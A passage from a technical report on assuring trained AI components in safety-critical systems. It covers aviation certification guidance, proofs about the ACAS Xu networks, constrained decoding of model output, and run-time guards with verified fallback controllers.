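Both programs have the same high-level requirement, to recommend the most economical altitude. But no low-level requirement specifies that w₁ should be 0.37, so a reviewer has nothing to check that value against. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies drafting rules for such components, describes the machine's low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

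Structural coverage, which aviation uses to show that tests have exercised enough of the code, is also uninformative for neural networks. In the fuel program from the aviation example, a test with an empty centre tank never reaches the instruction that opens the valve, so the coverage report shows a gap. A neural network has hardly any branches that a test could miss in this way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which want to certify such components.

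Guarantees about the surrounding code still hold. Unit types can ensure that the network receives a weight in kilograms, and a proof can show that the multiplications never read outside their memory. But neither guarantee establishes that the network's outputs are correct, because both would also hold for a network with random parameters.

### Performance over a domain

Correctness meant that every behaviour of the program meets its requirements, or B ⊆ R. For a trained model f, engineers usually claim something weaker:

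P(f's output for x is acceptable) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from D.

Here D is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is supposed to work, and δ is the error rate the engineers accept. For the altitude network, D might include aircraft weights from 50 to 75 tonnes and a range of winds and temperatures.

Suppose the engineers test the network on 10,000 flights not used in its training, and every recommendation is acceptable. By the reasoning behind t ≈ 3/λ, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 recommendations in 10,000 are unacceptable. This holds only if the test flights are a fair sample of the flights in service. Even then, the network could be wrong every time in some rare kind of weather that none of the test flights met.

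Covering the domain evenly is hard too. If the network has six inputs and the engineers divide the range of each into ten intervals, there are a million combinations, and 10,000 flights can reach at most 1% of them.

Testing cannot confirm a rate as low as one bad recommendation in a billion, either for a neural network or for conventional software. At level A, authorities accept evidence about requirements, code and tests instead of a measured failure rate. Much of that evidence comes from low-level requirements, which a neural network does not have.

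The European regulator EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, says the behaviour of AI systems may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. It asks for evidence that the system performs its function "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". EASA's newest draft guidance calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability, according to the summary in mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post. Engineers who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least show that the system was operating in conditions they had prepared for, though this is a weak substitute because the output may still be wrong.

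### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls the evidence that fills the gap learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it covers the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and cope with new or slightly disturbed inputs.

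The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, turns this into objectives but does not bind anyone. For the altitude network, the main ones would require Collins or another applicant to:

- define the quality of the data and check that the data meet it, including completeness and correct labels
- measure performance on data kept separate from the training data
- put a number on how much worse the network may perform on new flights than on the data used to develop it
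- show that moving the network from the training computers to the aircraft has not made it behave worse

The last objective matters because the aircraft's computer may store each weight with fewer digits. A proof could help here, for instance by showing that the altitudes from the trained network and the aircraft's version never differ by more than 10 feet anywhere in the domain. The aircraft's version would still reproduce any errors in the trained network's recommendations.

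The third objective was hard to meet when EASA wrote it, and the agency managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods. EASA has published the final report, written by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

At first, EASA will accept only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only below the two highest integrity levels, A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. They add that a trained component does not get a lower integrity level merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

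### What formal methods can add

Engineers can prove some properties of a network for every input in a range, although nobody wrote the network. Collins and EASA studied this in a joint project on a network that estimates how much useful life a component has left. Cofer (2023) lists stability, robustness and monotonicity among the properties they verified, and says the project mapped such methods to EASA's assurance objectives. In a simple form, with x as a measure of wear, two of these properties are:

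- Robustness: if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ′.
- Monotonicity: if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≥ f(x′).

The first means that a small measuring error, up to ε, changes the estimate by at most δ′. The second means that more wear never leads to a longer estimate. Tests on samples could not establish either guarantee. But a network that always outputs "100 hours" satisfies both, whatever the state of the component. The proof is therefore useful only when combined with measurements of accuracy, because it then rules out sudden jumps between the points that the engineers measured.

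Engineers produce these proofs by analyzing a finished network, so they have to repeat them after retraining. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods, along with run-time monitors and automatic test generation, as techniques "being explored" as acceptable evidence. The aviation supplement DO-333 goes much further, stating which tests a proof may replace and on what conditions.

Where engineers cannot fully explain how a model works, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. Its approach also includes monitoring in service. The altitude network's measured error rate may become outdated when an airline opens a new route, even though the software has not changed.

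### From concept papers to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal's detailed specifications respond to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. They would set general conditions for AI in aviation, and a second proposal would connect these to the rules for each part of the industry. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026.

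The first covers AI that assists people or works with them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says it deliberately limits the criticality of these systems at first and does not allow them to keep learning in operation. Organisations would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. They would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records.

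The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI on aircraft must meet the same standards as any other system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable. EASA agrees if "the same standards" means the same level of safety, but hardly any neural network could qualify if it means the same kind of evidence, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. The association also asks for systems whose processing people can understand and track, so it seems to want more than EASA's approach can deliver for a large network.

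Consultation on the proposal was due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In September 2026, the document still appeared as a proposed amendment in EASA's list of recent deliverables, which included neither a final version nor the second proposal.

The list includes Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit knowledge. It also explores "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August, and EASA still called the issue "proposed" in September.

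Mefby's summary describes one new form of credit in this draft. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its required integrity level could fall by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set minimum. The credit would be for a measured benefit in use, so a guarantee about how the system was built would count only if it helps to produce that benefit.

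### A standard still in draft

EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International have been writing a joint standard for trained components, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. Its draft treats one or more models, together with the processing of their input and output data, as a single "machine learning constituent". Developers would first specify, train and verify this constituent, then implement it under the usual standards for software and hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to check at the level of the system or software architecture whether the implemented network matches the trained one, since they cannot do so by examining individual software or hardware items.

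The first issue would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to level C. The drafting group had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Its presentation says that safety in machine learning "is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so measured performance replaces correctness here too. The same presentation also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model reaches the agreed thresholds, in which case a correct model can still give some wrong answers.

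The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more in August and September 2025. The group was aiming for publication in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

Publishing the standard may not settle the matter. EASA wants it to reflect experience from a wide range of projects, and worries that it will arrive too late for EASA's own rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work rather than on how to evaluate the finished model. This continues the dispute about whether a good method is evidence of a good product. The FAA's objection is stronger for AI than for conventional software, because developers can follow every prescribed training step and still produce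 a network that fails on some inputs.

### The FAA and the cruise-level network

The FAA has so far approved methods for individual projects instead of writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with less critical functions and models that no longer learn. When an applicant's technology does not fit the existing guidance, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record how the applicant will show compliance.

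Collins Aerospace used this route for its Recommended Cruise Level function, the real counterpart of the altitude example. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. It suggests economical altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets objectives. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain, its data and its training, along with test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out this means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the usual assurance still applied to the network, even though it was only one part of the software.

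The case is an important precedent but an unusually easy one. A conventional algorithm exists for the same task, so Collins could presumably calculate the right answer for any number of flights. Nobody has such an algorithm for recognising a runway in fog, the kind of task for which the industry most wants trained models. The case is also easier because a pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion.

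In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. The questions in the right-hand column are illustrations:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Question about a cruise-level network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | How far are its altitudes from those in the data? |
| Behaviour | Output inside and outside the operating domain | What does it suggest for an aircraft heavier than any in the data? |
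| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | How far off will it be on future flights? |
| Confidence | Statistical assessment of how good an output is | How reliable is the calculation behind a suggestion? |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | Can a small change in the wind move the suggestion by 4,000 feet? |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the data | Do the data include heavy aircraft in hot weather? |

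A proof of robustness could establish the component's sensitivity over the whole domain. A simple check that rejects weights above the permitted range would cover one part of its behaviour. Precision and expected error have to be assessed against data, and no guarantee about the program can replace that comparison.

American research has gone further than these approvals. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, examined ways to check AI components and limit the damage they can do, including run-time assurance. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* attempts an argument for a trained component at level A, which EASA's initial policy excludes. It uses the Overarching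 Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity, and shows how requirements might address the risks of a component whose behaviour nobody can fully predict or control. This second report is research rather than an approval, and it acknowledges that the approach needs further work.

### Medical devices and railways

The FDA also relies mainly on measured performance. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, it asks manufacturers to describe their data and show how well the model works for its intended patients, including relevant subgroups. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, covers models that change after authorisation. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. It may then release versions that fit the authorised plan without a new submission.

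Under such a plan, every permitted version has passed the stated tests. The manufacturer runs these tests on a sample of cases, so passing them is not a guarantee by construction, and a new version may still do worse on patients whom the sample does not represent.

Automated insulin dosing is closer to the interlocks described in earlier sections. In 2019 the FDA created a category for software that reads a glucose sensor and sends commands to an insulin pump. The conditions for this type of device, called special controls, apply whether or not the algorithm was learned from data. They require clinical data on performance and evidence that therapy stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails. A design that returns the pump to a preset rate whenever the connection drops can help meet the second requirement, provided that the preset rate is safe for the patient. It does not show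 that the software chooses good doses while the connection works.

Railway standards give less guidance on trained models. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 rates AI as "not recommended" for correcting faults at SIL 1 to 4. That entry covers one narrow use of AI and predates most current methods, so it is a poor guide to other uses, such as a network that detects obstacles on the track.

A more general technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional safety standards to the first. For the second, they need additional methods to cover what those standards cannot, and for the third, no known methods are enough. The report also places uses of AI on a scale. At one end, the AI makes decisions within a safety function, and at the other, separation and limits on its behaviour keep it from affecting any safety function. Memory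 partitioning could be part of the evidence for that separation. The report is only guidance, and ISO and IEC planned to develop the subject further in a technical specification, TS 22440.

### Where a guarantee earns credit

EASA's proposal, the FAA's early approvals and the draft of ED-324 all require a model that does not learn in service, which makes this guarantee by construction close to a condition of entry in aviation. If the aircraft stores the weights in memory that no program can change, every flight uses the network that the engineers tested. Without this guarantee, their measurements might no longer apply to the model in use. MAA (2025), a notice from the British military aviation regulator, likewise recommends that early applications keep their models fixed within a defined domain. It also notes that the design of the surrounding system can make the AI element less critical.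 This is similar to how an interlock can lower the class of medical software.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA also says that an AI tool that helps people develop or maintain aircraft may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. A language model that writes proofs for a separate checker, as in the work on C libraries, would be a good candidate. Checking memory safety alone would not be enough, because the verification must be full.

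| Claim | Guarantee that could support it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The code that runs the network has no run-time errors | Sound analysis of that code | As for other aviation software |
| The network in service is the one that engineers tested | Fixed weights | Expected for early approvals in aviation, but replaces no performance tests |
| The output of an AI development tool is right | Full, independent verification | May remove the need to qualify the tool, according to EASA |
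| Small input changes have small effects | Proof of robustness | Under study at EASA, with no settled rule |
| Insulin therapy stays safe when a connection fails | A safe preset response | Can help to meet an FDA special control |
| The model's recommendations are good | None | Authorities ask for measured or clinical performance |

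## Constraints built into an AI model or its output format

Engineers can guarantee some narrow properties of a trained model by restricting its output format or the functions its network can compute, but they cannot guarantee by construction that its recommendations are good. They can also train a network without such restrictions and then try to prove properties of it.

### Output that always fits the format

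A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. In constrained decoding, the software first removes every token that would break a grammar or a schema. A schema lists the fields an answer must contain and each field's type.

Suppose a model has to send a flow rate to an infusion pump, and the schema requires a field named "rate" that holds a number. The model has written the field's name, and three tokens could come next:

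| Next token | Original probability | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 25% |

When the schema requires a number, the software removes "unknown" from the possible next tokens, because a number cannot start with a letter, and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 100%. It repeats this process for every token and lets the answer end only when all required fields are complete, so every completed answer fits the schema. Mündler and colleagues built a system that applies the same idea to types in TypeScript code.

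The guarantee depends on the software that translates the schema into rules about tokens. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark of such software, distinguishes between schemas that a tool accepts and schemas that it enforces exactly. For example, a tool might accept a schema that caps the rate at 8 but still allow higher rates. Testing can hardly confirm exact enforcement, because a schema can permit infinitely many answers. An answer can also reach the length limit before it is complete.

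### Valid answers and right answers

Recent studies agree that constraining a model's output makes its answers valid, but disagree on whether it makes them more accurate. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the items on a receipt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) covers calls to software tools. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested small models on a set of puzzles and, separately, on 200 requests to schedule a meeting. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compares data formats across weaker and stronger models.

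| Source | Model | Valid answers, without and with the constraint | Correct answers, without and with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 78.6%, 100% | 77.1%, 98.6% |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Qwen3, 8 billion | up 15.5 points | up 5.5 points |
| Ray, puzzles | Three models, up to 1.7 billion | 61.5%, 100% | 19.7%, 11.0% |
| Ray, meetings | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 48.0% |
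| *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* | Hermes 4, 405 billion | – | 92.5%, 35.0% |

The constraint helps when a model has the right answer but formats it wrongly. In Chavan's receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The constraint made them output 4.98 instead, and their score on that task rose from 0 to 1. However, Chavan used only 14 tasks, so each one accounts for seven percentage points of validity. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, two model families already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint did not change their accuracy.

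Other errors remain because they fit the schema. One of Chavan's tasks called for a web search and then an email. The smallest model requested only the search, which was valid because the schema required at least one call. Another model requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This output received full marks because the scoring checked only whether each parameter was present.

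In Ray's meeting test, every answer had a valid format with or without the constraint, so format errors cannot explain the drop in accuracy. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the constrained model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but entered 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept. Of the 104 failures under the constraint, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error. Errors this uniform suggest that one model handled one field badly under this schema, so other systems may lose much less accuracy.

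Ray's broader explanation is that small models need room to write down intermediate steps. On two-step arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3% when the schema had room only for the answer. He recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint afterwards. But one of his three puzzle models became more accurate under the constraint, and Hermes 4 lost accuracy despite being a large model.

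The constraint also works one token at a time, so it can push a model into an opening that is valid but leads to a poor answer. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research that found a shift towards valid but worse answers. Field names may also affect the answer, because the model has to write them before it fills them in, so they can act as instructions. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) examines this effect.

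### Errors that used to be visible

In the flow-rate example, the most likely answer was "unknown". Without the constraint, the pump's software would probably have rejected this word and alerted someone, but instead it receives a well-formed 2 or 5.

In Ray's puzzles, 38.5% of the answers were malformed without the format constraint. About four fifths of these were also wrong, and a format check could have stopped them. With the constraint, almost none were malformed, but the proportion of answers that were well-formed but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

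Whether a malformed answer is a useful warning depends on the task. Ray's figures imply that 82% of valid answers to logic puzzles were right, compared with 14% of malformed ones. For arithmetic, the corresponding figures were 10% and 43%. A team that adopts constrained decoding should therefore find out what its old format check was catching. The team can also add "unknown" to the schema as a permitted value, but the model still has to use it at the right times. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that models varied widely in how well they avoided calling a tool when no call was appropriate.

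### Limits inside the network

Engineers can also restrict a network's numerical output through its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and the rules for its parameters. Penalising violations during training is a common alternative, but *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) notes that penalties do not guarantee that the trained network will obey the constraint.

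The simplest restriction is a bound. If z is the network's raw result, the last layer can compute

rate = 8 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For z = 2 the rate is about 7 mL/h, and no value of z produces more than 8.

A monotonic network guarantees that raising an input never lowers the output. One way to build it is to forbid negative weights. For example, in the neuron max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1) with x₂ = 5, raising x₁ from 2 to 4 raises the output from 3 to 4. With no negative weights, a higher input can't reduce the sum, and taking the maximum with 0 can't turn an increase into a decrease. Each layer therefore passes on values that have stayed the same or risen, so the network's output can't fall. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a more elaborate design.

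According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), this simple version with the usual neurons can only produce convex curves, whose slope never decreases. It could not represent a drug whose effect levels off at high doses. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network can approximate any monotonic function if its layers alternate between two kinds of neuron. In principle, requiring monotonicity then doesn't reduce accuracy, provided that the true relationship is monotonic. If the right dose rises with age in children and falls again in old age, a network that must be monotonic in age will be wrong for some patients.

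Designers can also limit a network's sensitivity, which *ENFORCE* (2025) lists among the characteristics that an architecture can guarantee. The condition, called Lipschitz continuity, is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|.

If each layer of a two-layer network can at most double a difference between inputs, the network can multiply that difference by at most L = 4, so a sensor error of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.4. A lower L protects better against noise but leaves the network less able to respond to real differences.

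### Projecting an answer onto an allowed set

A projection layer replaces the network's raw answer with the nearest permitted one. *Pinet* (2025) defines it as

y = the point z in C that minimises ‖z − y_raw‖²,

where C is the set of permitted answers. Suppose two drugs flow through one line that can carry 8 mL/h in total, and the network proposes 6 mL/h of the first and 4 of the second. The nearest permitted pair is 5 and 3.

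If the right rates were 6 and 2, the projection has improved the answer overall, since its distance from the right pair falls from 2 to about 1.4. Projection can never increase this distance when C contains the right answer and is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. But the first drug's rate was right before the projection and is now too low, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the total.

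*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* describes HardNet, a projection layer that preserves the network's ability to approximate any function that obeys the constraint. This does not guarantee that training will find a good approximation. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand less about how close such networks come to the best solution, especially when the projection changes the raw output a lot.

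Better figures exist for networks trained to be insensitive without a built-in limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. One design classified about 84% of test images correctly when the changes could be up to 2/255 of the brightness range, and about 57% when they could be up to 8/255.

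A limit built into the architecture holds for every setting of the free parameters, so unlike a proof about a finished network, it still holds after retraining. But it is not evidence that training succeeded. To establish that for the image classifiers, a verification tool had to examine the finished networks. It proved that the classification was correct and would stay correct under the changes for 66% of the images at the lower level and 35% at the higher level. These proofs cover only small variations of the images tested.

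### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known proofs about trained networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because certified aircraft computers have little memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

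The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network the system uses. That network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds. It scores each of the five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving that a property of a neural network holds for a whole range of inputs. The networks studied each have 300 neurons of the form max(0, sum), which output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons output 0, only linear equations remain, and these are easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property without fixing the combination first. It considers a neuron's two cases separately only if repeated corrections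 fail to settle that neuron's value. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, time ran out for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
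| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Three other rules for particular situations | 1 each | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

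The last failure was a real disagreement with the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the property.

### Why the proved properties did not prevent collisions

Each of these properties concerns a single run of a network, but a collision results from a long sequence of runs. A network that must advise a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead could comply by advising left one second and right the next, so that the aircraft weaves along its original course until it hits the intruder. The property also does not ensure that a turn comes early enough.

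Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's position, which in turn changes the network's next inputs. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They counted a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

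They started from every possible collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft too far apart for the system to be active. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute. When they replayed such paths with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided.

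In one encounter, a slow aircraft received advice to turn as soon as the fast intruder came within range, but the two still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

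Such encounters are rare enough for ordinary testing to miss. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random simulations produced about 17 collisions. For aircraft whose altitudes were converging, the same number of simulations produced 0.07 collisions on average, so most sets of that size would have included none.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision when using the original networks. These results show that proving plausible properties does not rule out collisions, even under ideal conditions. The networks were an early prototype, so the results do not show that a later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

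### Properties that do add up

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) had already shown that closed-loop proofs were possible for similar networks if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds. With looser bounds, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

A later method makes a property of single runs sufficient by deriving it from a proof about the whole system. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a car following another car as their example. Suppose the following car is 10 m/s faster and can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller decides once a second. It needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. In general, with speed difference v and gap g, the cars can still avoid a collision if

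g > v²/10.

If the gap is 25 metres, the controller may keep its speed for a second, because the remaining 15 metres are still enough. If the gap is 12 metres, it must brake, because a second later it would have only 2 metres left. The property to prove about the network is therefore:

if g > v²/10 now, the chosen action keeps g > v²/10 until the next decision.

This is an invariant, like the one that keeps two trains out of the same section, so cars that start far enough apart never collide. The network can still choose among the permitted actions for comfort or fuel economy.

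Teuber and colleagues applied this method to networks that give vertical collision avoidance advice, with one case for each of eight previous pieces of advice. For intruders in level flight, they proved two cases safe for unlimited time, leaving aside "clear of conflict", and found the other six unsafe. In one encounter, the network advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the two safe cases had counterexamples. These networks have only 270 neurons, and the method needs an existing proof of which actions are safe.

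Verification tools have also become faster. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove the first ACAS Xu property for 41 networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 competition that gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 property-network pairs. Another of its benchmarks requires invariants across the whole range of states in nine control tasks, but these networks are also small.

The tools are part of the trusted base, and they sometimes return wrong results. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, 8 of 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such result, nnenum had 58, and an early prototype had 955. Teuber and colleagues used an earlier version of nnenum.

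One remedy is for the tool to produce a proof certificate for a separate checker to verify, an approach Wagner and colleagues studied for aviation tools. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that one such checker itself used rounded arithmetic, so its results were also open to doubt. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a successor that avoids this problem and has been proved correct. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proof certificates from every tool that claims a property holds.

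### Constraints that state the hazard

A constraint's support for a safety claim depends more on what it requires than on how engineers enforce it. Suppose the hazard is a flow above 8 mL/h. A schema that only requires a number accepts 80. If the schema also sets a maximum of 8, and the software enforces it, the same decoding technique excludes the hazard for every answer, including those nobody tested. The set C from the discussion of types then contains no behaviour with this hazard, though it still contains many wrong doses. The engineers also have to show that the pump delivers the rate it receives.

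Engineers can test a constraint by trying to describe an accident that could happen even when the constraint is satisfied. This is easy to do for the calendar schema and the rule about intruders directly ahead. Under the car's braking rule, a collision can happen only if an assumption is false, for example if a distance reading is wrong or the brakes slow the car by less than 5 m/s². These assumptions are specific enough to investigate. A separate guard could also enforce the same rule on a network that nobody can verify.

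Few hazards can be captured by a single number, since an infusion rate of 8 mL/h may be harmless for one patient and fatal for another. A limit that reflects the hazard would have to depend on the drug, its concentration and the patient, which adds data that could be wrong. This weakens the evidence, but a fixed limit would provide even weaker evidence because it would not address the hazard for the more vulnerable patient.

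An output's format can be a hazard. If a malformed message can crash a pump's controller and stop drug delivery, a guarantee of valid format is strong evidence against that failure.

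## Guards around an AI decision component

A guard can enforce a rule like the car's braking rule on a network too large for any verification tool. It is a separate program, simple enough for engineers to verify. In each cycle:

1. The model reads the sensor data and proposes an action.
2. The guard predicts the state that the action would lead to, and checks whether a fallback could still keep the system safe from there.
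3. If it could, the system carries out the action. If not, the fallback takes over.

The fallback is a simple controller that engineers have verified, such as a program that applies full brakes. It can be slow or wasteful as long as it is safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the guard also returns control to the model once the system is safe and stable again.

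### When the guard has to act

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system safe. It excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a train travelling at 30 m/s, ten metres from a fallen tree, has not hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, determine whether a state belongs to this set by simulating the fallback from it. The system has to stay within its limits throughout the simulation and end in a condition that the fallback can maintain indefinitely, which for a train is standing still.

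Suppose a model chooses a train's speed, and the guard checks the choice once a second. After a brake command, the brakes take another second to respond and then slow the train by a metres per second, every second. If the guard orders braking immediately, a train at speed v can stop within the clear distance d as long as

v + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

This formula describes the recoverable set. But if the guard accepts the model's choice, it cannot intervene for another second, in which the train covers a further v metres. The train must still be in the recoverable set after that second, so the guard has to apply a stricter condition:

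2v + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

With a = 0.8 m/s² and 320 metres clear, the guard decides as follows:

| Speed the model chooses | Distance needed | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 40 + 250 = 290 m | allows it |
| 22 m/s | 44 + 302.5 = 346.5 m | refuses it |

The limit is about 21 m/s. A guard that used the first formula would act too late. At 20 m/s that formula gives 270 metres, so the guard would not intervene when 275 metres were left. One second later only 255 metres would be left, and the train would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s even with full braking.

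*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses machine-checked proofs for similar rules. One rule lets a learned controller accelerate a train only if the train could still brake in time afterwards. Such a proof depends on the numbers in the formula. If wet rails reduce the braking to 0.5 m/s², a train at 20 m/s needs 440 metres to stop. A guard still set to 0.8 m/s² would allow this speed with 320 metres clear, and the train would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. Engineers could always use 0.5 m/s², but this would lower the speed limit with 320 metres clear from 21 to 17 m/s, even on dry rails.

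The clear distance can also be wrong. If no sensor detects the tree, the guard may use 2,000 metres instead of 320. It then lets the model keep running at 20 m/s until the train hits the tree.

### From Simplex to a standard for aircraft

This design predates its use with AI. *GURU* (2026) credits it to Sha's 2001 work on the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple verified one and switches to the simple one near the edge of the safe region. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first wanted it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers on running systems. A trained model poses a similar problem because it may outperform the old controller, but nobody can verify it.

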